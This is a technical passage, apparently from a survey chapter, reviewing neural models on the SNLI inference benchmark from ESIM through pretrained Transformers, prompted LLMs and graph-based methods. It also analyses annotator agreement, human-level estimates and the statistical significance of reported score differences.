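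An accuracy of 86% does not show that 86% of SNLI needs no understanding of sentence structure. The words alone often leave only one likely arrangement. A caption containing "man", "eating" and "sandwich" is almost certainly about a man eating a sandwich. $G$ also receives each hypothesis word along with its average from the premise, so it can learn to associate certain words with certain labels regardless of the premise. The accuracy figure does not distinguish this from comparing the two sentences.

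On the development set, decomposable attention was more accurate than the match-LSTM on neutral pairs (83.6% against 81.6%) but less accurate on contradictions (85.8% against 87.4%). Both models wrongly predicted entailment for "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar" and "Three women are at a bar". They did the same for a premise about a woman who closes her eyes while playing the cello and the hypothesis "The woman has her eyes open". According to Parikh and colleagues, many of the pairs that every model they compared got wrong have a single critical word, like "open" here, which the models miss among the many good matches.

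### ESIM

The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) brings back the LSTMs and keeps the steps of attending, comparing and aggregating. In *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) built it in five stages.

1. A bidirectional LSTM reads each sentence, giving every word a vector that reflects its context: $\bar a_i$ for the premise and $\bar b_j$ for the hypothesis.
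2. The alignment scores are dot products of these vectors, $e_{ij} = \bar a_i \cdot \bar b_j$, without a separate network $F$. Softmax and weighted averages then give each word its counterpart, $\tilde a_i$ or $\tilde b_j$, from the other sentence.
3. The model joins each word, its counterpart, their difference and their product:

$$m_{a,i} = [\,\bar a_i;\; \tilde a_i;\; \bar a_i - \tilde a_i;\; \bar a_i \odot \tilde a_i\,]$$

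The model treats the hypothesis words the same way. A small layer shortens these comparison vectors, and another bidirectional LSTM reads them in sentence order. For each sentence, the model takes the average and the maximum of every component. It joins the four resulting vectors, and a classifier with one hidden layer chooses the label.

InferSent also computes differences and products, but only once, between the vectors for the two whole sentences. ESIM computes them for every word and keeps the sign of the difference, which InferSent discards. The classifier can therefore, in principle, distinguish a premise with "dogs" and a hypothesis with "animals" from the reverse.

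ESIM scored 88.0% with 4.3 million parameters. Chen and colleagues then removed or replaced one part at a time, a procedure called ablation, and trained the model again:

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete ESIM | 88.0% |
| No second LSTM (simple layers instead) | 87.3% |
| No attention from premise words to the hypothesis | 87.2% |
| Sums instead of average and maximum | 87.1% |
| No difference or product | 87.0% |
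| No attention from hypothesis words to the premise | 86.5% |
| No first LSTM (simple layers instead) | 86.3% |

All these losses are statistically significant, but none exceeds 1.7 points. The largest comes from removing the first LSTM, so it helps to know a word's context before aligning it. Looking up hypothesis words in the premise matters more than the reverse, which makes sense because the hypothesis is the sentence under judgment, but the reverse still adds 0.8 points. Rocktäschel and colleagues had found no benefit from two-way attention, and suspected that using the same LSTM in both directions was the problem, since entailment is not symmetric. ESIM benefits even though it also shares its first LSTM between the sentences, so that explanation is probably incomplete.

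Chen and colleagues also built a version that follows grammatical trees and aligns phrases as well as words. It scored 87.8% alone, and averaging its probabilities with ESIM's gave 88.6%. The combination scored 88.2% when the trees merely joined neighbouring words, so grammar seems to account for about 0.4 points. The tree model took about 40 hours to train, compared with about 6 for ESIM. At least one of the two models was right on 91.7% of the test pairs, so they made somewhat different mistakes.

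### What the successors added

After ESIM, the gains became small. In the table below, an ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions the researchers combine, usually copies of one design trained from different random starting values.

| Model | What is new | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (2016) | comparison vectors read by an LSTM | 88.0% | 88.6% (with the tree model) |
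| DIIN (2017) | a full grid of word comparisons | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| KIM (2017) | word relations from WordNet | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| ESIM with ELMo (2018) | word vectors from a language model | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| DRCN (2018) | attention in five connected layers | 88.9% | 90.1% |

**DIIN.** *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) introduced the Densely Interactive Inference Network, which compares every premise word with every hypothesis word by taking the componentwise product of their vectors. It keeps the whole product, whereas an alignment score reduces the comparison to one number. The products form a grid with one row per premise word, one column per hypothesis word and 448 numbers in each cell. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, then scans the grid for local patterns.

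This richer comparison did not beat ESIM's single-model score on SNLI. Gong and colleagues ran their ablations on the more varied MultiNLI, where replacing each cell of the grid with a single similarity score lowered development accuracy from 79.2% to 75.2%. Removing a simple marker for words that occur in both sentences lowered it by one point overall, but by about ten points on pairs with opposites. The richer comparison may therefore be more useful on text harder than captions.

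Mirakyan, Hambardzumyan and Khachatrian (2018) tried to reproduce DIIN from scratch, in a report that reuses the original title. They traced the main difference from the original to how the parameters were adjusted and how they chose which trained version to keep. Such details can matter as much as the architecture when models score within a point of each other. Decomposable attention scores 84.7% in a later comparison, 1.6 points below the original figure.

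**KIM.** ESIM has to learn from the training pairs that a wheat field is not a corn field. It has little evidence for this if "wheat" in one sentence is never paired with "corn" in the other. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, supplied such facts from WordNet. Their Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM) receives five numbers for every word pair, for synonyms, opposites, more general terms, more specific terms, and words that fall under the same general term. "Dog" and "wolf" get a 1 for the last of these. The number for more general terms shrinks with distance in WordNet's hierarchy, so "dog" gets 0.875 with "canid" and 0.75 with "carnivore".

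KIM uses these numbers in three places: to raise the alignment scores of related words, to enrich the comparison vectors, and to weight the words in the final pooling. With all the training data, it gained 0.6 points over ESIM, and only the enriched comparisons helped significantly. With 0.8% of the data, or about 4,000 pairs, the results were very different:

| Where KIM uses WordNet | Accuracy with 0.8% of the training data |
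|---|---|
| Nowhere (ESIM) | 62.4% |
| Pooling only | 63.4% |
| Alignment only | 66.6% |
| Comparison only | 70.3% |
| All three | 72.6% |

ESIM seems to learn most of the word relations that the SNLI test requires from half a million training pairs. It doesn't learn such relations in general, since it scored only 65.6% on a separate test built around substituted words, where KIM scored 83.5% and decomposable attention 51.9%.

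**ELMo.** A GloVe vector is the same wherever the word occurs. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, computed a new vector for each occurrence. They trained LSTMs on about 30 million sentences of unlabelled text, to predict the next word when reading forwards and the previous word when reading backwards. The ELMo vector of word $k$ is a weighted sum of the network's three layers:

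$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

The inference model learns the weights $s_j$ and the scale $\gamma$. Adding these vectors to ESIM raised its accuracy from 88.0% to 88.7%, averaged over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.17. The spread suggests that the gain is real, but that the difference from KIM's 88.6% is too small to rank the two models. On the development set, Peters and colleagues got 88.9% by adding ELMo before ESIM's first LSTM, 88.7% by adding it after, and 89.5% by doing both.

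**DRCN** compares the sentences at five levels, whereas the models above do so at one. Kim, Kang and Kwak introduced it in *Semantic Sentence Matching with Densely-connected Recurrent and Co-attentive Information* (2018), stacking five bidirectional LSTMs and applying attention at each. Each layer receives the previous layer's inputs, states and attention averages, so later layers cannot overwrite an early comparison. A compression step keeps the vectors from growing too long.

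For the pair "Several men in front of a white building" and "Several people in front of a gray building", attention in the first layer linked many similar words. By the fifth layer, the strongest link was between the two buildings, and the network predicted contradiction. The complete network scored 89.4% on the development set. A plain stack of five layers scored 87.8% with attention and 85.3% without it. Attention added 2.5 points to the plain stack, more than all the additional connections together. Combining eight copies of Kim and colleagues' complete network raised test accuracy by 1.2 points to 90.1%, a larger gain than the single network's 0.9 points over ESIM.

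### When alignment misleads

Aligning "dogs" with "animals" and checking that one is a kind of the other is a valid step of inference only if the two words play the same part in their sentences. Alignment by itself does not check this.

Decomposable attention in its basic form computes the same sums for the premise "A man bit a dog" and the hypothesis "A dog bit a man" as it does for "A man bit a dog" paired with itself, because each word in one sentence has an identical word in the other. If it correctly labels the identical pair an entailment, it must wrongly label the reversed pair an entailment too.

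In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in padded arm protection "being bitten by a German shepherd dog", and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog". Some words in the premise, such as "being" and "by", have no counterpart in the hypothesis, but they would also have none if the hypothesis were "A dog bit a man", which is true. A model that compares words without regard to their order has to give both hypotheses the same label, so it will get one of them wrong.

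*Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) tested this systematically by taking SNLI premises with a subject, a verb and an object, and swapping the subject and object to make 971 contradictory hypotheses. Each hypothesis has the same words as its premise, apart from small changes such as "play" to "plays". If those changes are set aside, a model that ignores word order and accepts every sentence as following from itself would get all 971 wrong.

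Models with LSTMs can avoid the error because the vector for "man" can record whether the man comes before or after the verb, but they do so only sometimes. Given "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain" and "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog", the match-LSTM correctly predicted contradiction, while both versions of decomposable attention predicted entailment. But for "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play", the match-LSTM predicted entailment too. Rocktäschel and colleagues noted that their attention easily detects when a hypothesis only reorders the words of the premise. This helps if the reordering preserves the meaning, but it leads to errors in cases like these.

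A related weakness concerns direction. "Dogs" entails "animals" but not the reverse, while the alignment score in ESIM is the same either way. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018) exchanged premise and hypothesis throughout the SNLI test set and measured how often each model still gave the original label:

| Model | Entailment, original order | Entailment, swapped | Contradiction, original order | Contradiction, swapped |
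|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 88.0% | 8.7% | 85.9% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 88.4% | 32.4% | 86.1% | 70.1% |
| KIM | 89.5% | 9.5% | 84.5% | 79.6% |

When the two sentences are swapped, most entailments should disappear and most contradictions should remain. ESIM still labeled almost a third of the swapped entailment pairs as entailment, though some of these are presumably paraphrases that hold in both directions. KIM did much better on both entailments and contradictions, probably because its WordNet values for "dog" with "canid" differ from those for "canid" with "dog". InferSent's low figure for entailment is less impressive given that a model that ignores word order fell to 8.0%. That drop may be because the second sentence of a swapped pair is long and contains many details missing from the first, and such pairs are usually neutral in the training data.

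Extra training data can fix only some of these failures. InferSent learned to tell who is more cheerful than whom after Dasgupta and colleagues added such comparisons to its training set, and an LSTM-based model such as ESIM could presumably learn who bit whom in the same way. Extra data would not help decomposable attention in its basic form, because it ignores word order and so receives the two hypotheses as the same input.

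## Pretrained Transformers and the highest scores

ELMo gave ESIM word vectors from a network already trained on a lot of unlabelled text. From 2018, researchers trained a large network on unlabelled text (pretraining), then reused the whole network by continuing to train it on SNLI's labelled pairs (fine-tuning).

### Pretraining

The networks are Transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Pretraining needs no annotators, because the network predicts words that are already in the text. OpenAI's GPT (2018) learned to predict the next word. Later that year, Google's BERT learned to fill in words hidden at random. Facebook's RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer.

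Suppose the hidden word is the last one in "Two dogs are running through a field". "Field" is a better guess than "couch", and a network that predicts hidden words well over billions of words must learn a good deal of grammar and facts about where dogs run. About half of the SNLI pairs that Bowman counted by hand rely on this kind of everyday knowledge.

### How a Transformer labels a pair

Both sentences enter the network as one sequence:

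1. The program joins a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and an end marker.
2. Each word or marker becomes a vector that also encodes its position, so the order of the words counts.
3. Many layers of self-attention update all the vectors.
4. A small output layer turns the final vector of the start marker into three probabilities.

In each layer, the network computes three new vectors from the current vector of word $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The update is then

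$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i' = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. This is the familiar procedure of scoring, softmax and averaging, but $j$ now runs over every word of both sentences. "Animals" in the hypothesis can draw on "dogs" in the premise and on "outdoors" in its own sentence at the same time. RoBERTa-large, the version in many of the SNLI experiments, does this 16 times in parallel in each of its 24 layers, with further processing in between.

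Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, write the output layer as

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h_{\text{start}})$$

In RoBERTa-large, $h_{\text{start}}$ has 1,024 numbers, so $W$ has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 parameters. Fine-tuning learns these from scratch and also adjusts the network's other 355 million parameters, which already have useful values from pretraining.

In GPT, each word can attend only to the words before it, so the hypothesis can draw on the premise but not vice versa. The model predicts the label from the last marker in the sequence.

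ESIM has built-in steps for aligning the words of the two sentences and for subtracting and multiplying their vectors. A Transformer can compare the sentences in every layer, but it has no component built for this and learns any comparison it makes through training. The same network can classify film reviews if it is given a different output layer.

Pretraining also greatly reduces the need for labelled pairs. KIM had reached 72.6% with 0.8% of SNLI's training data. OpenCodePapers, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 82.7% for a version of the Transformer MT-DNN trained on 0.1% of the data, or about 550 pairs, and 86.0% for one trained on 1%. MT-DNN had also trained on labelled data for other tasks, so not all of its advantage over KIM comes from unlabelled text.

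### The record from 2018 to 2021

The first Transformer on the list kept by the Stanford NLP Group is GPT, at 89.9%. It beat a single DRCN by one point but fell just short of the DRCN ensemble. Networks based on BERT then passed both. The figures below come from the same list, whose parameter counts leave out the word vectors:

| Network | What it adds | Parameters | Training set | Listed accuracy |
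|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | pretraining of a Transformer | 85 million | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| SJRC (2018) | BERT with semantic roles | 308 million | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| MT-DNN (2019) | training on several tasks | 330 million | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| SemBERT (2019) | BERT with semantic roles | 339 million | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| CA-MTL (2020) | parts that adapt to each task | 340 million | 92.6% | 92.1% |
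| RoBERTa with self-explaining layer (2020) | a layer that weights stretches of text | over 355 million | not given | 92.3% |
| EFL (2021) | training on MultiNLI first | 355 million | not given | 93.1% |

Semantic roles record who did what to whom, which the word-matching models got wrong in the example of a dog biting a man. MT-DNN and CA-MTL share one network among several language tasks, so labelled examples from one task can help with another. The self-explaining layer scores stretches of text by how much they contribute to the prediction, mainly to show people which phrases mattered.

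It is hard to tell how much these additions helped. With 9,824 test pairs, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about half a point either way, while the successive gains from MT-DNN to the self-explaining layer are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Comparing the models' answers on each pair could detect smaller differences, but the list contains only total scores.

The choice of pretrained network and the details of fine-tuning matter at least as much as additions to the network. *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) lists BERT-large at 90.1% and RoBERTa-large at 91.7%, both without additions. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large themselves in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* and got 89.9%. The two RoBERTa-large results differ by 1.8 points, which is more than the difference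 between the results for SJRC and the self-explaining layer.

About one training label in eleven would probably fail a majority vote. MT-DNN matched 97.2% of the training labels, so it must have matched many of those that would fail. CA-MTL matched only 92.6% but did better on the test set.

### Entailment as Few-Shot Learner

Wang and colleagues designed their method, EFL, for tasks with very few labelled examples. EFL turns other tasks into inference. To classify the review "I am in love with these actors", the network takes the review as the premise and "This is a great movie" as the hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis. If there are more than two classes, each has its own description, and the network outputs the class whose description is most likely to be entailed.

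The network first trains on MultiNLI, so it can recognise entailment before it is applied to the new task. With eight labelled examples per class, EFL reached 90.8% on a set of film reviews, compared with 60.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

But SNLI is already an inference task, so EFL has nothing to convert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that on such tasks their method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining difference is that RoBERTa-large is trained on MultiNLI before SNLI. EFL's SNLI score therefore reflects the additional labelled pairs rather than a new way of framing the task.

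The benefit is clearest when SNLI examples are scarce. With eight examples per label, or 24 in total, the network that had already trained on MultiNLI scored 81.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning gave 38.4%. With the full training set, the reported score rises from 77.6% to 93.1%, but the lower figure is an average with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so some of the training runs probably failed. The gain is only 1.4 points over the 91.7% that Banerjee and colleagues list for RoBERTa-large.

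The 93.1% also appears to be a development-set score rather than a test score. Wang and colleagues report that they evaluated their sentence-pair tasks on the full development sets, and they give the number of SNLI pairs as 9,842, which is the size of the development set, not the test set. The Stanford NLP Group's official list nevertheless includes the score among the test results, where it is the highest. Accuracy on the test set may well be close to 93.1%.

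### UnitedSynT5

In December 2024, Banerjee and colleagues reported 94.7% for UnitedSynT5, the highest SNLI score on OpenCodePapers. They suspected that SNLI's limited variety was holding classifiers back, and had a language model write more hypotheses:

1. They set aside 27,469 training pairs as examples and used the other 521,898 to generate new ones.
2. For each of these, the text generator FLAN-T5 XL received the premise, a label and two of the examples, and wrote a new hypothesis to fit the label.
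3. A classifier labelled the new pairs. The researchers discarded those on which it disagreed with the requested label, as well as exact copies of existing data. This removed 54,216 pairs and left 467,683.
4. They trained a new classifier, based on the pretrained network GTR-T5, on the original and generated pairs together.

The generator produced "A young boy is eating a kiwi" as a contradiction of the premise about a boy eating a banana while an elderly woman watches. It produced "The people are in a classroom" as a neutral hypothesis for "Several people paying attention to a lecture".

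These are plausible SNLI pairs, but they add less variety than one would expect from their number. All the premises come from SNLI, so the scenes are the same. The filter also keeps only pairs whose label the existing classifier predicts, so the new data is unlikely to correct that classifier's mistakes.

Banerjee and colleagues say they also follow EFL, by which they mean putting the label into the hypothesis. The classifier would receive text such as "It is raining. This is neutral" and decide whether the whole statement is true or false. Wang and colleagues describe their own treatment of inference tasks differently.

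It is also unclear how this produces a score. A true-or-false classifier would have to judge each test pair three times, once with each label, and then choose the label that seemed most likely to be true. Banerjee and colleagues write that every pair yields three versions, but don't explain how they combine the answers. Elsewhere they describe a classifier with three outputs, one per label, which would not need labels in the hypothesis. If the correct label had been in the test input, the classifier could have copied it, but copying would have given a score of nearly 100%, so the score of 94.7% suggests that this didn't happen.

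UnitedSynT5's results on e-SNLI are also odd. Because e-SNLI adds written explanations to SNLI's pairs, a classifier given only the sentences should score nearly the same on both. The larger model scored 94.7% on SNLI and 94.0% on e-SNLI, but the smaller one scored 93.5% and 89.8%. Banerjee and colleagues do not explain the gap.

Even taken at face value, the scores don't isolate the effect of the generated pairs. The smaller version has 335 million parameters and scores 0.4 points above EFL's probable development score. The larger version, with 3 billion parameters, scores another 1.2 points higher. The results include no classifier of either size trained without the generated data, so size and the choice of pretrained network could account for much of the gain.

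### Scores in 2026

The Stanford NLP Group's list ends with EFL in 2021, and the newest entry on OpenCodePapers is UnitedSynT5. Neither list has an SNLI score for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or any later model from their developers. These developers seem to have stopped reporting SNLI scores, though an absence from two lists doesn't prove it.

Researchers still fine-tune smaller models on SNLI. In September 2026, Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and it scored 91.6%, equal to MT-DNN's score from 2019. Before fine-tuning, it scored 34.3%, about the same as guessing. Boufouss and colleagues conclude that all of its competence comes from fine-tuning. That seems too strong, because a model can encode a lot of information about everyday things without connecting it to three unfamiliar labels.

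The alternative to fine-tuning is prompting, in which a model receives instructions in ordinary language and its parameters stay fixed. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), for example, prompted GPT-4o-mini to answer with one word: "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, prompted six small open models on ten samples of 600 SNLI pairs. They then tried to improve the answers with facts about words from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge:

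| Model | Prompt alone | With word relations and decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| llama3.2 | 61.5% | 69.8% |
| llama3.1 | 63.1% | 74.7% |
| gemma2:2b | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| gemma2 | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| phi3 | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| phi3:medium | 87.4% | 87.8% |

Most of these scores are below the first LSTM's 77.6%. Giving a model examples helps somewhat, and *MERGE* (2025) cites a result of 70% for Llama-3.1-8B given five examples.

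The word relations fall into four groups. The first contains hypothesis words that are equivalent to or more general than a word in the premise, such as "animal" when the premise has "dog". The second contains opposites and differences, such as "cat" and "dog". The third contains hypothesis words that are more specific than their counterparts in the premise, and the fourth contains those with no known relation to the premise. The model makes four predictions, each with one group in the prompt, and a decision tree trained on other labelled premise-hypothesis pairs determines the final label.

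Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez believe that the relations fill gaps in the models' knowledge. But on SNLI, prompts with a single group of relations generally lowered accuracy. On SICK, a majority vote among the four answers did no better than the original prompt, while the decision tree did better. Part of the gain may come from the tree learning how each model's usual answers correspond to the annotators' labels. A tree trained on answers to four ordinary prompts, without the word relations, would help separate the two explanations.

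Larger prompted models also trail fine-tuned ones on MultiNLI, the closest relative of SNLI, but not on every inference test. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) has the following accuracies:

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3, prompted | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |

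The prompted models beat RoBERTa on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong classifiers, which suggests that they are not simply worse at inference. More likely, several hundred thousand MultiNLI pairs teach a fine-tuned network where the annotators draw the line between entailment and neutral. RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs, too few to teach much of this. The RoBERTa network used on ANLI was larger than the others, so the comparison across columns is only approximate. Still, the prompted models' low scores on SNLI may partly reflect unfamiliarity with its labelling conventions, which even people find hard to state.

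### Replacing sentences with graphs

Fine-tuned Transformers are accurate, but their hundreds of millions of parameters make it hard to tell what a prediction is based on. Boufouss and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use only a list of simple facts that people can check, instead of the sentences themselves. One of their examples has the premise "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches" and the hypothesis "The children are outdoors".

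One language model splits each sentence into short statements, such as "The girls are in a park". Another converts these statements into triplets, each made of two words and one of 28 permitted relations. Together, "girl, CapableOf, play" and "soccer, ReceivesAction, play" mean that a girl plays soccer. The triplets of a sentence form a graph, with the words as points and the relations as links. The program then adds facts from ConceptNet, for example, that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors. Finally, Qwen3.5-0.8B reads the triplets as text and chooses the label.

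They fine-tuned the same model on the original sentences for comparison:

| Test | Sentences | Graphs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 |

The SNLI difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Three runs with graphs alone scored between 89.2% and 90.4%, and only one run used sentences alone. The model scored 92.1% when given both sentences and graphs.

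The triplets discard much of what English can express. They don't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", and they have no proper way to represent "taller than", "at least three" or "may". SNLI accuracy barely drops, which fits the finding by Williams and colleagues that modal verbs and comparatives are rare in the corpus. This suggests that most SNLI inferences need only a few simple facts about a scene. It doesn't mean that SNLI can be solved from an unordered set of words, because the triplets still record who acts and who is acted on.

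The larger loss on ANLI is due partly to harder inferences and partly to relevant details that are lost before classification. ANLI premises are several sentences long, the program that splits them got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI sentences, and each statement can yield at most eight triplets. A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, since about 600,000 more pairs from other corpora raised ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points on average.

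Removing the ConceptNet facts did not hurt performance on SNLI. In a matched run, the model scored 89.5% without them and 89.2% with them. Boufouss and colleagues take this as a sign that SNLI's inferences are simple enough to make from the graphs of the two sentences alone. But nothing in the graphs of the soccer example links "girl" to "child" or "park" to "outdoors". The pretrained classifier probably already encodes these facts. If so, a reader who checks every triplet still can't see everything the prediction depends on.

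### Replacing sentences with propositions

*Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, October 2026) describes a system in which a logic program, rather than a neural network, makes the final decision. The system translates each sentence into a logical formula made of short propositions. A small neural network, the linker, then decides for each proposition in the hypothesis whether some proposition in the premise entails it, contradicts it or does neither.

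In one of their examples, the premise is $a \wedge b$, where $a$ is "dog runs" and $b$ is "cat sleeps", and the hypothesis $c$ is "dog moves". The linker's choice determines what the logic program can derive:

| Link between $a$ and $c$ | What the program finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $a \to c$ | the premise cannot be true with $\neg c$ | entailment |
| $\neg(a \wedge c)$ | the premise cannot be true with $c$ | contradiction |
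| none | both $c$ and $\neg c$ remain possible | neutral |

SNLI has labels only for whole sentences, so it doesn't show which links are correct. During training, the logic program computes the label that follows from each of several possible sets of links, and the linker learns to favor sets that produce the correct label.

The system scored 78.2% on SNLI, while the same small network scored 85.2% when given whole sentences. Both were trained on only 30,000 SNLI pairs. On the two parts of MultiNLI's validation data, the gap was about 18 points, compared with 7 on SNLI. Feng and Bikakis examined 500 errors from each dataset and found that the translation had lost or distorted some meaning in 54% of the SNLI cases and 87 to 89% of the MultiNLI cases. As with the graphs, translation preserves the meaning of simple scene descriptions better than that of other kinds of text.

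The logic makes each decision easy to follow, but the links it depends on can be wrong. On separate sets of proposition pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, the linker recognised at least 96% of the entailments but fewer than half of the neutral pairs, because it tended to predict entailment where there was none. Different sets of links can also lead to the same label, so the system can label a sentence pair correctly for the wrong reason.

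## What human level means on this test

The best classifiers match SNLI's gold labels on about 93% of pairs, while a single annotator matches them on 89.0%. Bowman and colleagues calculated the 89.0% from the same five votes that decide the gold labels, rather than by having people take the test.

### How much the annotators agree

For the roughly 57,000 pairs with five labels, they report these figures:

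| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| All five annotators chose the same label | 58.3% |
| One annotator's label matches the gold label | 89.0% |
| One annotator's label matches the writer's label | 85.8% |
| The writer's label matches the gold label | 91.2% |

Some agreement would occur even if everyone guessed. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is how often two annotators of the same item agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If $n$ people label item $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them choose label $j$, then

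$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1), \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items and $p_j$ is label $j$'s share of all votes. Five people form ten possible couples. In a 4–1 vote, six of the ten couples agree, so $P_i$ is 0.6, and in a 3–2 vote it is 0.4. With three equally common labels, $P_e$ is 3 × (1/3)², or one third.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. SNLI's overall kappa is 0.70, which corresponds to a $\bar P$ of about 0.80, so two people who judge the same pair choose different labels about one time in five. Kappa is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Neutral is probably lowest because annotators have to decide when a likely detail becomes a definite one. Bowman and colleagues think these values are probably conservative, because many annotators did very unequal amounts of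 work.

### The human score in a model paper

*DR-BiLSTM* (Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues, 2018) lists an estimated human performance of 87.7% on the test set and 97.2% on the training set, defined as the average accuracy of the five annotators against the gold label. Its own LSTM-based classifier scored 88.5% on the test set, and the paper remarks that recent networks surpass humans. It credits the human estimate to Gong and colleagues, who created DIIN, but their table of SNLI results lists only models.

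The 87.7% is evidently the same statistic as the 89.0%, but for the test pairs alone. The 97.2% is higher because about 93% of the training pairs have only one label, which is also the gold label and so always matches. It doesn't mean that people did better on those pairs. If annotators match the gold label 89.0% of the time on the remaining pairs, the average over all training labels comes to 97.1%.

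When classifiers passed human level depends on the human figure used. ESIM's 88.0% in 2016 was already above 87.7%, while DRCN's 88.9% in 2018 was still just below 89.0%.

### Why a classifier can beat a single annotator

A classifier scores best by predicting the label that most people would choose, and half a million examples train it to do that. A person gives only their own reading. If 85% of people favoured the same label for each pair, to take an invented figure, one person would give that label 85% of the time. A program that always gave it would match the majority of five voters about 97% of the time, because it is rare for three or more of the five to choose a different label. The program could therefore score higher than a person without understanding the sentences any better.

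A fairer comparison would be with a group of people. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance this way for GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MultiNLI. *OCNLI* (2020) followed their procedure for a Chinese inference corpus. Five students who had not worked on the corpus labelled 20 practice pairs, read the answers with explanations, and then labelled 300 test pairs. Their majority label counted as the human answer. Human scores estimated this way are 92.0% and 92.8% on the two parts of MultiNLI. Annotators agreed about as much on MultiNLI as on SNLI, so a new group of five would probably score near 92% on SNLI too, close to the best classifiers. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey, also warns that pooling crowd workers' labels can raise the human score.

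The 89.0% also flatters individual annotators, because each person's own vote helps to set the gold label. Suppose three people choose entailment and two choose neutral. The gold label is entailment, so three of the five count as correct, or 60%. Now compare each person with the other four:

- Each of the three who chose entailment faces two votes for entailment and two for neutral, so there is no majority to match.
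- Each of the two who chose neutral faces three votes for entailment and one for neutral, and is in the minority.

When five annotators split 3–2 on a pair, none of them agrees with a clear majority of the other four. If a tie counts as half a match, agreement on the pair falls from 60% when each label is compared with the majority of all five to 30% when it is compared with the other four. Unanimous and 4–1 votes give the same result under both methods.

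Each annotator's own vote counts toward the gold label, which raises the 89.0% human figure but not the classifiers' scores. The published percentages imply that the gold label got only three votes on about 14% of the pairs. If nearly all of these were 3–2 splits, comparing each annotator with the other four would lower the human figure to about 85%.

### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

The test pairs are a sample, and a classifier would score slightly differently on another 9,824 pairs of the same kind. At an accuracy $p$ of 90% on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

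$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{9{,}824}} \approx 0.0030$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.6 points.

Two classifiers tested on the same pairs share some of this luck, so the uncertainty in their difference depends on how many pairs only one of them gets right. ESIM and its tree-based version scored 88.0% and 87.8%, and at least one of them was right on 91.7% of pairs, so exactly one was right on 7.6%, or about 750 pairs. With that much disagreement, a difference in accuracy has to reach roughly 0.55 points to be significant at the 5% level.

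Many gaps in the rankings are smaller. The Stanford NLP Group's list has DIIN at 88.0% and another model at 88.1%, and KIM, ESIM with ELMo, and DRCN differ by at most 0.3 points. *StructBERT* (2019) reported a new record of 91.7% with a version of BERT that used different pretraining tasks, but its lead over SJRC was 0.4 points, or about 39 pairs.

Ghaeini and colleagues report that their 0.5-point lead over ESIM is significant (p < 0.001). If they compared the two models' answers on each sentence pair, a p-value that low would require that exactly one model was right on no more than about 220 pairs. That seems unlikely, since ESIM and its own tree-based version differ on 750.

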